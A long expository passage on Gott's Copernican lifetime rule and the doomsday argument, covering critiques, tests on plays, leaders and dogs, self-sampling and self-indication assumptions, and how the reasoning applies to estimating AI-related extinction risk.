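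Even a crude time scale can change a forecast greatly. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for 99 years (they next won in 2016), so Gott's rule gave them an even chance of going another 99 without a win. Caves pointed out that players' careers and owners' tenures are much shorter than 99 years. If each of the 30 clubs has an equal chance every season, the probability of another 99 years without a title is only 3.5%. He presented this as a reasonable model with a very different answer, not necessarily the right one.

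### Why anyone would choose this prior

According to Monton and Kierland, Gott defends the Jeffreys prior by arguing that speculation alone will hardly produce a "smarter" one. He adds that any intelligent observer could adopt the Jeffreys prior, and that its results agree with the Copernican principle. Monton and Kierland find this last point circular, since it can't persuade anyone who already doubts the principle.

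They prefer an argument from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which starts from the premise that neither the time of arrival nor the unit of time should affect the forecast of someone who knows nothing. A visitor to the geyser park has no reason to forecast differently on a Monday than on a Tuesday. As for units, suppose he reads "10 minutes" on a geyser's stopwatch and forecasts, with 95% confidence, that the eruption will last between another 15 seconds and another 6½ hours. He then notices that he misread the stopwatch, which says "10 years". If he knows nothing about geysers, he should scale up his interval by the same factor, to between about three months and 390 years. If he is unwilling to, he must have some idea of how long eruptions last. Jaynes proved that the Jeffreys prior is the only prior that meets both requirements.

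The prior also explains why the visitor would be more surprised to see the older geyser stop. It gives the geyser that has been erupting for 10 minutes a one-in-three chance of stopping during the five minutes he watches, and the one that has been erupting for 10 years a chance of about one in a million.

Those numbers fit most people's intuitions, but the intuitions may have another source. Gott points out that of the Seven Wonders of the Ancient World, only the pyramids still stand, and they were by far the oldest when the list was drawn up. He also advises against boarding a ship that has not already completed many successful voyages. Monton and Kierland suspect that we find such examples persuasive because we make an inference to the best explanation. The pyramids are probably so old because they are extremely sturdy, and sturdy things tend to last. They stress that Gott's official argument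 needs no such step, because the prior alone gives the forecast. But if our confidence that old things will last comes from what we know about stone and ships, it is weak evidence for a prior that is supposed to represent knowing nothing.

Monton and Kierland themselves think that Jaynes's proof, which they call beautiful, seldom applies in practice, because we usually know something about the time scale involved. If we pass a couple who married one minute ago, the rule gives an even chance that the marriage ends within the next minute. Nobody would believe that, because we know about marriages. For geysers, they think it reasonable to replace minutes with years but not with billions of years, when the life of the Sun begins to matter. Where we know little, they expect forecasts to resemble Gott's but not match them exactly.

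Statisticians routinely use priors of this kind. Kass and Wasserman write in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* that most Bayesian analyses in practice take their prior from some formal rule. They add that Jeffreys first thought of such priors as the unique way to represent ignorance, and later as something to choose by convention. A conventional prior usually does little harm because a large body of data soon outweighs it, but Gott's forecasts rest on a single number, so the convention strongly influences the answer. A similar complaint on Crooked Timber is that the approach in effect assumes we have no relevant information beyond one observation.

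### Refusing to choose

Sober would make no forecast until there are data. He was thinking of species and expected most biologists to agree with him. Monton and Kierland reply that Gott does have a piece of data, the age, and that Sober really wants evidence for the prior. They also see no harm in using Gott's rule while waiting for better information.

They then try to answer the geyser example on Sober's behalf. For all the visitor knows, nearly every geyser erupts for slightly more than 10 years, and most of those in the park began about 10 years ago. Old eruptions would then end all the time, and an eruption would rarely end after 10 minutes. With no data, the visitor can't rule this out, so he can't say which ending should surprise him. Monton and Kierland reply that this is one possibility among many, and that those in which the old geyser's end is surprising seem more likely to them.

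But calling some possibilities more likely than others means having a prior, which Sober declines to do. Monton and Kierland rely on intuition, and they admit that his position is neither illogical nor necessarily incoherent, only hard to maintain in practice. That seems fair. Sober can refuse to state a probability, but someone deciding whether to pitch a tent beside the geyser has to act on some view of how long it will last.

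Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, looks for a way to keep probabilities without claiming to know more than we do. He finds it suspicious that Gott gets a definite forecast from a lack of knowledge. He blames the Jeffreys prior rather than the assumption that we live at a random moment, because the prior would still yield a definite forecast, though a different one, if we assumed instead that we live in the first tenth of humanity's history, or the last.

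He draws on the philosopher John Norton, who argues that a single probability distribution cannot represent ignorance. Norton requires, among other things, that a representation of ignorance not depend on how we describe the question and not add up as probabilities do. The Jeffreys prior breaks the second requirement. It makes a duration between 1 and 100 years exactly twice as probable as one between 100 and 1,000, and someone who knew nothing would have no grounds for that opinion.

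Benétreau-Dupin instead uses a set of priors and accepts only the conclusions that follow from all of them. The priors are proportional to $1/T^{\gamma}$, for every $\gamma$ greater than 1. A large $\gamma$ puts most of the weight on short durations, and a $\gamma$ near 1 spreads it out to much longer ones. He keeps Gott's assumption that we observe the process at a random moment in its lifetime, and uses each prior to find a total duration that the process has a 95% chance of not exceeding. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, he writes, this upper limit grows without bound, so the set gives no forecast.

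His formulas give a different result. With the factor $1/T$ for a random moment, the limit is $20^{1/\gamma}$ times the present age, which approaches Gott's own limit of 20 times the age as $\gamma$ approaches 1. So Gott's upper limit would hold under every prior in the set, and the total duration would probably be less than 20 times the present age.

The argument does work if we update in Caves's way instead. The limit is then $20^{1/(\gamma-1)}$ times the age, which has no ceiling:

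| $\gamma$ | 95% limit on total duration, with the factor $1/T$ | The same limit, updating as Caves does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 times the age | 4.5 times the age |
| 2 | 4.5 times | 20 times |
| 1.5 | 7.4 times | 400 times |
| 1.1 | 15 times | 10 trillion times |

Gott's rule is the second row of the last column, where the prior is $1/T^2$. The priors below it allow much longer futures.

None of these priors contains a time scale, so the lack of one is not enough to single out Gott's rule. With Caves's updating, each prior gives a hazard of $c/T$, where $c$ is $\gamma - 1$, and a chance of $1/(1+Y)^c$ of lasting at least $Y$ times the present age longer. The visitor who misread the stopwatch could use any of them and keep his numbers when he changed minutes to years. Jaynes's proof singles out one prior because he also requires each factor of ten to have the same weight. Under the other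 priors, each factor of ten might have half or twice the weight of the one before. A change of unit then multiplies all the weights by the same amount, which cancels out of the forecast.

So the lack of a time scale fixes only the form of the forecast, and the value of $c$ must come from elsewhere. Gott's rule sets $c$ at 1, which gives a process a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. That chance is 71% at $c = 1/2$ and 25% at $c = 2$. Someone who accepts Benétreau-Dupin's whole set can put the chance anywhere between 0% and 100%.

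## Tests on plays, world leaders and dogs

Records of things that have ended can show whether something has about a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Gott began collecting such records on the day *Nature* published his paper, and he thinks they support his argument.

### The plays and leaders of 27 May 1993

That day, Gott found 44 plays and musicals listed in *The New Yorker* as running on and off Broadway. He telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open, then worked out the 95% interval. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within their limits. By 2016, 42 had closed, all still within their limits, according to *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017), a discussion on the website MetaFilter that quotes Gott's book *Welcome to the Universe*. Gott remarked in the book that he could be wrong about the last two and still be right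 95% of the time.

At 95% confidence one expects about two misses in 42, so the plays did slightly better than expected. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* came close to missing. It had been open for 24 days, which gave it an upper limit of 936 more, and it ran for another 765.

Gott followed a larger sample of political leaders, all 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day. In his 2007 paper he counted 295 correct predictions and 17 wrong ones, a success rate of 94.55%, with one case still open. The expected number of wrong predictions was 16. He assumed that nobody would stay in office past the age of 100.

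In September 1993, three correspondents of *Nature* applied the rule to Britain's Conservative government, then 14 years old, and predicted that it would last between 4.3 months and 546 years longer. It lost power 3.6 years later.

Caves was unimpressed by successes of this kind, because anyone could do just as well by guessing a very wide interval. The upper limit of Gott's 95% interval is always 1,521 times the lower one. Caves thought the real test was whether to believe the high probabilities that the rule gives to very long futures. His example was the musical *Cats*, which had run for 6,263 days by the end of November 1999. The rule gave it one chance in five of running for at least another 68.6 years. It closed 285 days later, and the rule had given only a 4% chance that it would close that soon. The closing was still inside the 95% interval, whose lower limit was 161 days.

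Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the paper came out, illustrates the same problem at the other end. Gott compares three 95% intervals for the time Clinton had left:

| Basis of the prediction | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 3 days | 4,953 days |
| Terms served by earlier presidents | 72 days | 4,295 days |
| Those records plus the constitutional rules | 226 days | 2,796 days |

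Clinton left office after 2,795 days, so all three were right, the narrowest by one day. But Gott's rule also gave a 50% chance that Clinton would leave office by 1 October 1993, and a 74% chance that he would leave within a year. Anyone who knew that American presidents serve four-year terms would have rejected those odds.

### Six old dogs

Caves wanted Gott to commit to predictions about individuals whose ages were known, and he chose dogs because their lives are short enough for both men to see the result. In late 1999 Caves asked his physics department about their pets and put a notarized list of 24 dogs in his personnel file. For each of the six dogs older than ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age at the time.

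The rule gave each dog an even chance, but Caves offered odds of 2 to 1. Gott would win $2,000 for each dog that succeeded and lose $1,000 for each one that failed. If he believed his rule, he could expect to come out $3,000 ahead. He would lose money overall only if at least five of the six dogs failed, and the chance of that was 11% by his rule.

Gott declined the offer. Physics World reported that he considered the bet biased against his theory and quoted him as saying, "I don't do bets." In May and June 2008, Caves learned from the owners that all six dogs had died. None of them could have doubled its age before December 2009, so Caves would have won $6,000. Under the rule, the chance that all six would be dead by then was less than 1%.

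Gott was right that Caves had picked dogs he expected to win money on. As The New York Times pointed out, choosing the dogs over ten required prior information. But someone who believes the rule has no reason to object to that choice, since under the rule an old dog is exactly as likely to double its age as a young one. If Gott thought the old dogs were a worse bet, he was using what he knew about how long dogs live.

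Gott preferred to be judged on all 24 dogs. When he checked in April 2000, every dog was still alive and had passed its lower limit. The longest-lived dog on record reached 29.4 years, so only a dog younger than about nine months in December 1999 could outlive its upper limit without breaking the record. Two puppies, Brandy and Koko, were that young. Gott therefore expected his intervals to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs, or about 92%.

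That is a fair defence of the 95% figure as an average. But Gott used the dogs' ages and a record of how long dogs live to name in advance the two puppies that might break his rule. An owner of either puppy could have done the same. Yet Gott also told his readers that the formula should work for their own dog, because it is unlikely to be special. That advice is reasonable only if the dog's age is unknown.

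### Two long waits in baseball

The Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917. In 1996 Gott predicted with 95% confidence that they would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077, if the team still existed. They won in 2005, and Gott counts this as a success.

Caves calculated that under the rule they had only a 10% chance of winning by 2005, compared with 26% if every club had the same chance each season. Similarly, when Caves wrote about the Cubs in 2008, the rule gave them only about an 8% chance of winning within the nine seasons it took them to win the 2016 title. With equal chances for every club, that figure is also 26%.

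Both titles fell inside Gott's 95% intervals, and two are too few to choose between the models. But both waits ended sooner than the rule suggested. A likely reason is that people asked about these clubs because they had waited so long. Their waits were among the longest in their group, just as the six dogs were among the oldest in theirs.

### The same successes, sorted by age

Gott chose plays and leaders without regard to how long they had been running or in office, so his rule was bound to succeed at close to the 95% rate that random sampling guarantees. The rate for leaders would have been far from 95% only if many terms had begun or ended around 27 May 1993, for example because half the world's governments had just changed. A rate close to 95% is good evidence that this did not happen, but not that the rule is right about a leader whose time in office we know.

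In *Lifetime prediction from only present age* (2001), Ledford, Marriott and Crowder promised to establish unambiguously whether the method is valid, because "confusion still reigns" about it. But in 2008 Caves listed their article among five that had cited his critique and, in his opinion, had not understood it.

A better test would sort the cases by age and check whether the rule works for the young and the old separately. Gott does not do this, but his 2007 paper gives the necessary figures for twelve things that were in progress in 1993 and have since ended:

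| In progress in 1993 | Age (days) | Time left (days) | Time left divided by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* | 7 | 10 | 1.4 |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 | 765 | 32 |
| Bill Clinton's presidency | 127 | 2,795 | 22 |
| *Oleanna* | 226 | 234 | 1.04 |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 | 2,803 | 3.6 |
| John Major's time as prime minister | 938 | 1,435 | 1.5 |
| Democratic control of the US Senate | 2,336 | 586 | 0.25 |
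| *Cats* | 3,885 | 2,663 | 0.69 |
| Marriage of Charles and Diana | about 4,300 | about 1,200 | 0.28 |
| Saddam Hussein's presidency | 5,064 | 3,604 | 0.71 |
| Britain's Conservative government | about 5,100 | about 1,300 | 0.26 |
| Democratic control of the US House | 14,024 | 586 | 0.04 |

All twelve fall within the 95% limits, and exactly half lasted at least as long again, as the rule predicts. But those six were the youngest. If the rule worked at every age, the cases that lasted that long should be mixed with the others throughout the table.

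These twelve are not a proper sample, because Gott picked them as notable examples and some of them ended together. The Democrats lost both houses of Congress on the same day, and Major left office when his party lost power. Still, one would expect this pattern from things that typically last some years, and elections, terms of office and theatrical fashions all work on that scale. Such a thing probably has most of its life ahead of it when it is a few weeks old, but probably not once it has lasted for decades.

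Predictions can also fail outright for the youngest cases. Clinton's presidency lasted 2,922 days, so its first fortieth ended in early April 1993. Had Gott's paper come out in March, Clinton would have outlasted his upper limit. For most of his first weeks in office, anyone who expected him to serve even one full term would have expected the prediction to fail.

Gott has some evidence that a politician's time in office is informative. The political scientists Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle studied 2,256 leaders for their book *Of Time and Power*. As Gott quotes them, they could predict how much longer a leader would hold power with more confidence from his time in power so far than from any other variable they examined. This finding does not follow from random sampling alone, so it supports Gott better than his own success rate does. But it does not show that a leader has a one-half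 chance of lasting as long again, however long he has already been in power. It also rests on records of past leaders, which are the kind of data Sober wanted before making any forecast.

### A sample of one

There are no such records for an AI catastrophe. We have only one civilization, and we did not draw it from a sample. To repeat Gott's test, we would need many civilizations that had developed advanced AI, each observed at a moment unrelated to its history. About 95% of the intervals would then be right, even if we had no idea why some civilizations survived and others did not.

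Gott thinks his rule may be the best we can do without such records. His successes with plays and leaders do not support that view, because they are averages over many cases of different ages. Caves could tell that a ten-year-old dog was unlikely to live much longer because many other dogs had lived and died before it. Nobody has watched other civilizations develop AI, so we cannot tell whether ours is early or late in its lifespan.

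## The doomsday argument from birth rank

Another argument about whether we are early or late in human history is based on counting people instead of years. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie first published it in 1989. Roughly 60 billion people have lived so far, so anyone alive today has a *birth rank*, or place in the order of all human births, of about 60 billion. We would be among the very first people to live if humanity settles other planets and lasts for millions of years, but our rank would not be unusual if humanity dies out soon. Carter and Leslie conclude that an early end is more probable than we thought before considering our rank.

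Gott has applied his rule to births, but the rule has a fixed prior. Carter and Leslie let people start from whatever prior they think the evidence supports, then shift some probability from larger total numbers of people to smaller ones. Monton and Kierland give the example of people who see almost no hope of intelligent life lasting more than a million years. Gott's rule would make them more hopeful, whereas the Carter–Leslie argument can only make them less hopeful. Benétreau-Dupin shows that someone who starts from the Jeffreys prior gets the same forecast from both.

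### From 5% to 98%

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) works through an example with only two possibilities: a short history, in which 200 billion people will ever live, and a long history, in which 200 trillion will. Suppose that after considering asteroids, nuclear weapons and every other danger, you give the short history a probability of 5% and the long history 95%. You then take account of your birth rank, which is 60 billion.

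Both histories contain a 60-billionth person, so your rank rules out neither. But if you think of yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives, your chance of having that particular rank is 1 in 200 billion in the short history and 1 in 200 trillion in the long one. Your rank is 1,000 times as likely in the short history, so

$$P(\text{short}\mid\text{rank}) \;=\; \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95/1000} \;\approx\; 0.98 .$$

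This reasoning is uncontroversial when applied to urns. If one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000, and you draw number 7 from an urn chosen by a coin toss, you can be 99.999% sure that you drew from the urn with 10 balls.

With more than two possibilities, one rules out every total smaller than one's rank $r$ and divides the prior probability of each remaining total $N$ by $N$:

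$$p(N\mid r)\;\propto\;\frac{p(N)}{N}\qquad\text{for } N\ge r .$$

Two critics, Korb and Oliver, suspected that the large shift came from allowing only two possible totals. Bostrom answers with one of their own examples, in which every total up to about 2 trillion people is equally probable. The expected total still falls by over 43%.

How much the argument should alarm someone depends on their prior probability for the short history. Someone who starts at one in 1,000 ends up at about 50%, and someone who starts at one in a million ends up at 0.1%. Leslie stresses that the argument only shifts probabilities, and he hopes it will persuade people to take more care. Even the short history includes another 140 billion births, which would take about a thousand years at the present rate.

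### Why treat yourself as a random draw

The calculation relies on what Bostrom calls the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random observer from your reference class. Here that class is all the humans who ever live.

Nobody drew us at random from humanity, and Mark Greenberg, reviewing Leslie's *The End of the World* in the *London Review of Books*, calls it a mistake to think that we can in general take ourselves to be random samples of it. Bostrom replies that SSA only specifies what probabilities to assign and doesn't require a real lottery. Suppose you don't know whether Sweden or the United States has more people, and you find that you are a Swede. That is some evidence that Sweden has more people, and it gets no weaker when you also learn your passport number and your family tree.

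He also points to the argument's success rate. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humanity, 90% of them will be right, though any Cro-Magnons who guessed this will have been wrong. But this is the same kind of average as the success rate of Gott's intervals, and it doesn't settle what someone who knows their birth rank should believe.

A better reason to accept SSA comes from cosmology. Neal (2006) describes it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* before offering an alternative to SSA. In a large enough universe, somebody will get a misleading measurement of any quantity, so we would learn almost nothing from the mere fact that somebody observed a result. But if we may treat ourselves as random observers, we can trust our measurements, because most observers are not misled.

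SSA also has strange consequences. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would cause great destruction without killing everyone. We firmly resolve to colonize space if and only if it explodes. Colonization would hugely increase the number of people who ever live, so an explosion would put us in the first tiny fraction of humanity. By the reasoning above, we should now think an explosion very improbable. The same reasoning applies even if the star has already exploded and the effects have not reached us yet.

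The physicist Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, calls this ridiculous and blames the kind of reasoning behind it. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, defends SSA against a similar example. He argues that the story contains no contradiction, because no effect in it can prevent its own cause. This defence is weak, since few people would let a resolution about space colonies change their estimate of what happens inside a star.

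### Who belongs to the reference class

Olum uses a coin toss to show how much depends on the choice of reference class. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten humans in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he also creates 990 chimpanzees, in rooms 11 to 1,000. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If your reference class contains only humans, you were bound to be in one of those rooms, so the probability of heads is still one half. If it includes chimpanzees, you had only a 1% chance of being there after tails, so heads is 99% probable. You therefore need a view about chimpanzees' minds to say how the coin probably fell, even though you know you aren't a chimpanzee.

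Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which many people are content to leave to individual judgement. Neal rejects the comparison, arguing that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas choosing a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which should not affect our beliefs about facts. This is his main reason for thinking the doomsday argument absurd.

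Bostrom accepts that the doomsday shift would disappear if we knew of many extraterrestrial civilizations and knew what share of them stayed small. A random observer is more likely to belong to a large civilization than to a small one, and this exactly offsets the lower probability of having an early rank in a large civilization. If we only suspected that extraterrestrials exist, the shift would remain, and the argument would suggest that a larger share of civilizations stay small than we had supposed.

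Olum finds it very strange that our prospects could depend on places too far away ever to affect us. Bostrom answers that observers in those places change only what we should believe, not what happens here. This addresses Olum's objection about causation, but anyone using the argument still has to make an assumption about the population of the universe.

### Evidence from existing at all

The most discussed reply to the doomsday argument adds a second assumption, the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), which says that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, because they give you more chances to be one. SIA therefore multiplies the prior probability of each history by the number of people in it, just as Caves multiplies the prior for a process by its duration $T$. Updating on your birth rank then divides by that same number, so the two steps cancel.

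| | Short history (200 billion) | Long history (200 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, from known dangers | 5% | 95% |
| SSA alone, knowing your rank | 98% | 2% |
| SSA and SIA, before you know your rank | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| SSA and SIA, knowing your rank | 5% | 95% |

The philosopher Dennis Dieks first discussed the idea in 1992. Two years later, Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed that the cancellation is exact. Olum defended the idea in detail in a 2002 paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly*.

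His defence uses the coin toss again, but now every room holds a human, with ten humans after heads and 1,000 after tails. Suppose you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Someone who accepts only SSA would assign heads a probability of 99%. Olum thinks the odds are even, because the first ten rooms hold ten people either way.

He then describes two experiments that could actually be carried out. In the first, the experimenter tosses the coin and picks subjects at random from a very large pool of volunteers, ten for heads or 1,000 for tails. If you volunteer and are picked, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, since tails meant 100 times as many places. If you then find that your room number is ten or less, the odds return to even. In the second experiment, the experimenter has promised you a place whatever the coin shows. Taking part is then no evidence about the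 coin, so a room number of ten or less makes heads 99% probable.

Olum expects everyone to agree about both experiments. People disagree about which one resembles being born. He chooses the first, because all its subjects can reason in the same way. In the second, after tails, at least 990 of the 1,000 subjects had no promise that they would be included whichever way the coin landed. To apply the second experiment to real life, you would have to believe that the world was bound to contain you but not most of the other people in it.

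Dieks himself never accepted SIA as a general principle. Benétreau-Dupin quotes his complaint that "armchair philosophizing would suffice for deciding between cosmological models". Dieks (2007) reaches the same cancellation in another way, arguing that our ordinary probabilities already take our place in history into account. We can use what we know about asteroids or weapons to predict the coming centuries only because we know the date. If we forgot the date, those probabilities should change drastically, and learning it again would change them back. On this view, Leslie is wrong to adjust the 5% for our place in history because that figure already reflects it.

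Ćirković was not persuaded by an earlier version of this argument. He says the cancellation works on birth ranks rather than dates only if Dieks conditions on the number of observers, which amounts to assuming SIA. Still, Dieks has a point about where the 5% comes from, because a person who estimates the risk of nuclear war this century is not imagining someone who might live in any century.

### The presumptuous philosopher

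Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment about two theories of the universe. Physicists find them equally plausible, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as probable. As Neal explains, the philosopher would hardly change his mind if the experiment went against him, since the chance of fraud or error in any experiment is far greater than one in a trillion.

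The first of Olum's two answers is that the philosopher is right, provided the theories were equally plausible before anyone counted observers. If universes of both sizes existed, everyone would agree that we are almost certainly in one of the larger ones, and he sees no reason to treat possible observers differently from actual ones.

His second answer is that we should perhaps distrust theories in proportion to the size of the universe they imply. If a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises $10 tomorrow, you will probably refuse. You will still refuse if he promises $10 million, so your confidence in him must fall at least as fast as his promises grow. A similar penalty on large universes would cancel the advantage that SIA gives them, so the physicists would still need to run their experiment.

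This second answer could undermine Olum's own case, because applying the same penalty to large human populations would cancel SIA there too and return the probability of the short history to 98%. He needs a reason to penalize enormous universes but not enormous human futures.

Neal separates two versions of the story. If the theories differ only in how densely observers fill a universe of a given size, he thinks the philosopher's reasoning is correct. If they differ in the size of the universe, he thinks no clear conclusion is possible, so the story gives no reason to reject SIA. The doomsday argument is not about the size of the universe, which supports his position.

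Leslie pointed out another awkward consequence of SIA. Suppose an astronomer predicts that planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, and we then find the Sun at that distance. We would expect this success to strongly support the theory. But Olum has to say that the theory was very improbable to begin with, because it allows so few observers, and that its success only makes it as probable as a rival theory in which planets are everywhere. He admits that this is quite counterintuitive.

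Bostrom rejects SIA but still thinks the doomsday argument fails. He would sample moments in observers' lives rather than whole observers, and let the reference class differ from one moment to another, so that reasoners can avoid the doomsday conclusion. Ćirković thinks sampling moments leaves the conclusion essentially unchanged, so Bostrom's objection seems to depend on the choice of reference class.

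### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal drops both assumptions. He applies the ordinary rule that you should use all your evidence, including all your memories. But he uses your memories only to establish that *someone* with exactly those memories exists. He leaves out the fact that this person is you, which is *indexical* information because it concerns your place in the world rather than what the world contains. He therefore calls the method Full Non-Indexical Conditioning.

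In one of Neal's examples, an experiment has anywhere from 1 to 20 subjects, with each number equally probable. You are one of the subjects, and you want to know how many there are. The chance that any given subject has your age, hair colour, schooling and opinion of rice pudding is minute. The chance that at least one subject has them all is about 20 times as great with 20 subjects as with one. This makes 20 subjects about 20 times as probable as one. SSA and SIA together give the same answer, but Neal gets it without a reference class.

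The method leaves the probabilities of the two histories of humanity at 5% and 95%. Each history contains one person with your birth rank, and the chance that this person has all your memories is the same in both, because later births don't affect it. Neal assumes that the universe is not so large that it probably contains several people with identical memories. He is still somewhat pessimistic about our future, but his reason is that we see no sign of extraterrestrials, which he counts as ordinary evidence.

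Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, put the indexical information back. Their method, Full Indexical Conditioning, uses two facts about an imaginary reasoner called Alice: that someone with all her characteristics exists, and that she is the one "selected" from the whole population. If $N$ people ever live and Alice's rank is $r$, the probability of both facts is

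$$P(\text{Alice exists and is selected}) \;=\; \varepsilon\times\frac{1}{N}\qquad\text{for } N\ge r ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tiny chance that the person of rank $r$ has all of Alice's other characteristics. Neal's method has only the factor $\varepsilon$, which is the same for every $N$ and so changes nothing. The factor $1/N$ comes from the selection, and it is the one that Carter and Leslie use.

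SIA would add a factor of $N$, because a larger population has more places where Alice could be. Brewer and colleagues get no such factor because their description of Alice includes her rank, and only one place fits it. If they left her rank out, the factor of $N$ would appear, but learning her rank would then divide by $N$ a second time. The resulting shift away from very large populations, which they describe as mild, is small between totals of similar size but is a factor of 1,000 between Bostrom's two histories.

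They add the selection because they think Neal's method makes all of us reason like the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose Alice has no idea how often life arises on suitable planets, so she gives each factor of ten in the rate the same prior probability. Under Neal's method, her own existence makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one such planet in a thousand. With the selection included, she learns only that observers are common enough that there would probably be some somewhere.

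Neal had considered this alternative and thought it required each person to have some unique "essence" beyond their memories. Brewer and colleagues offer a less mysterious picture, in which a professor writes a computer program to analyse its user's memories and draw conclusions from them. If the universe contains $N$ observers, the professor can't predict which of them will use the program, so each has a chance of $1/N$. But this picture has one user however many people exist, much as one place was certain in Olum's second experiment however many places there were. Readers who think being born is more like the first experiment have no reason to accept this picture.

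Brewer and colleagues also accept a result that others have used as an objection to the $1/N$ factor. If Alice were the last person alive after a worldwide calamity, she could count backwards from the end of humanity and find that she ranks first, which should shift her beliefs towards a smaller past population. They point out that the shift would matter little, because she would know far more about past populations than we know about future ones.

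Their boldest claim is that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. To show this for the doomsday argument, they compare our own species with the genus *Homo*, which also includes extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals. Let $N_S$ be the number of *Homo sapiens* who ever live, $N_H$ the number of all *Homo*, and $f$ the fraction $N_S/N_H$. Then

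$$\frac{1}{N_H} \;=\; f\times\frac{1}{N_S} .$$

If we draw Alice from the whole genus, her evidence favours a small genus. The right-hand side shows that the same evidence also favours a small total for our species and a the species making up a large share of the genus. Alice can therefore run one doomsday argument for the species and another for the genus. Her birth rank is higher in the genus, which includes everyone born before our species appeared, so her forecast for the genus is more hopeful. On this account, people who choose different classes are mostly answering different questions.

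That seems right, but people can also disagree about a single question. Someone who wants to know only $N_S$ will divide by $N_S$ if Alice comes from the species and by $N_H$ if she comes from the genus. The results agree if the prior for $f$ is independent of $N_S$, and can differ otherwise. Brewer and colleagues say they have given only intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

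### What the argument implies about AI

The calculation does not depend on how humanity ends. Suppose the 5% probability of a short history consists of 1% for extinction by AI and 4% for everything else. The argument raises these to 19.6% and 78.5%, so AI still accounts for a fifth of the risk. According to Bostrom's summary, the threats Leslie mentions are nuclear weapons, meteors, high-energy physics experiments and nanotechnology.

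A small number of births need not mean a catastrophe either. Bostrom notes that humanity could last for millions of years without many more births if the population fell drastically or people lived much longer. Conversely, many people could still be born after a catastrophe in which AI permanently took control but left a large human population alive. The argument would make that future less probable to the same degree as it would a flourishing future with equally many people.

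The argument's conclusion also depends heavily on whether the reference class includes artificial minds. If it does, the class could continue long after the last human died, so an early end for humanity would not by itself make our rank typical. If the class excludes them, the number of machines that replace us doesn't affect the argument. Gott assumed that artificial minds belong to the class when he asked his readers why they were not intelligent machines themselves.

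Brewer and colleagues mention large language models only to say that we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether such models, or dogs or ants, are conscious. They don't think a reference class has to consist of conscious beings, since one could treat a rock as a sample of rocks in the same way. They add that if we are interested in consciousness, being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of all conscious beings. This is a much milder version of the Edge essay's argument against a machine takeover.

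Artificial minds also show how the choice of class can change the answer to a single question. Suppose that 200 trillion of them will exist whether human history is short or long. If only humans count, the probability of the short history rises from 5% to 98%, as before. If the machines count too, there are 200.2 trillion observers in the short history and 400 trillion in the long one. Being any particular human is then only about twice as likely in the short history, so its probability rises to 9.5%. Neal's method gives 5% whether or not the machines count.

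Olum doubts that the danger we face depends much on how many people lived before we acquired the technology to destroy ourselves. In his view, we are in danger now because we have that technology and lack good safeguards. If we get through this period, he thinks we will probably colonize the galaxy and then have a good chance of surviving for a very long time.

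## Applying the rule to AI: which start, which clock, which ending

Olum blames the danger on a technology, not on the number of people born before it. Someone who agrees with him could still apply Gott's rule to the age of the technology instead of the age of the species. But people can reasonably disagree about when AI began. Histories of the field usually start with a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Most of the public first took notice in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. One could also keep Gott's starting point, the origin of *Homo sapiens*, since a catastrophe would happen to the species.

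In October 2026 these starts give ages of 70 years, just under 4 years, and about 200,000 years:

| Start | Even chance of an end within | 95% survival interval | Chance of an end within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 years | 1.8 to 2,730 years | 12.5% |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 years | 37 days to 156 years | 71% |
| Origin of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |

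The ten-year chance is more than 14,000 times as high for the newest start as for the oldest. The two figures may be compatible as stated, since they describe different things, but a small change of wording makes them contradict each other. The period in which humans have lived in a world where ChatGPT has been released began in November 2022, and it will end only when humanity does, because nothing can undo the release. Gott's rule therefore gives humanity a 71% chance of dying out within ten years when applied to this period, but a 0.005% chance when applied to the species.

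In *Against the Copernicans*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007) found a general version of this problem. Suppose one play has been running for 30 weeks and another for 10. The rule gives the older play a 3/4 chance of still running 10 weeks from now, and the younger play a 1/2 chance. But both plays have been running at the same time for 10 weeks, so the rule also gives a 1/2 chance that both will still be running 10 weeks from now. If the chance that both survive equals the chance that the younger one does, then the older play must survive whenever the younger one does, and nothing about the two plays justifies that certainty.

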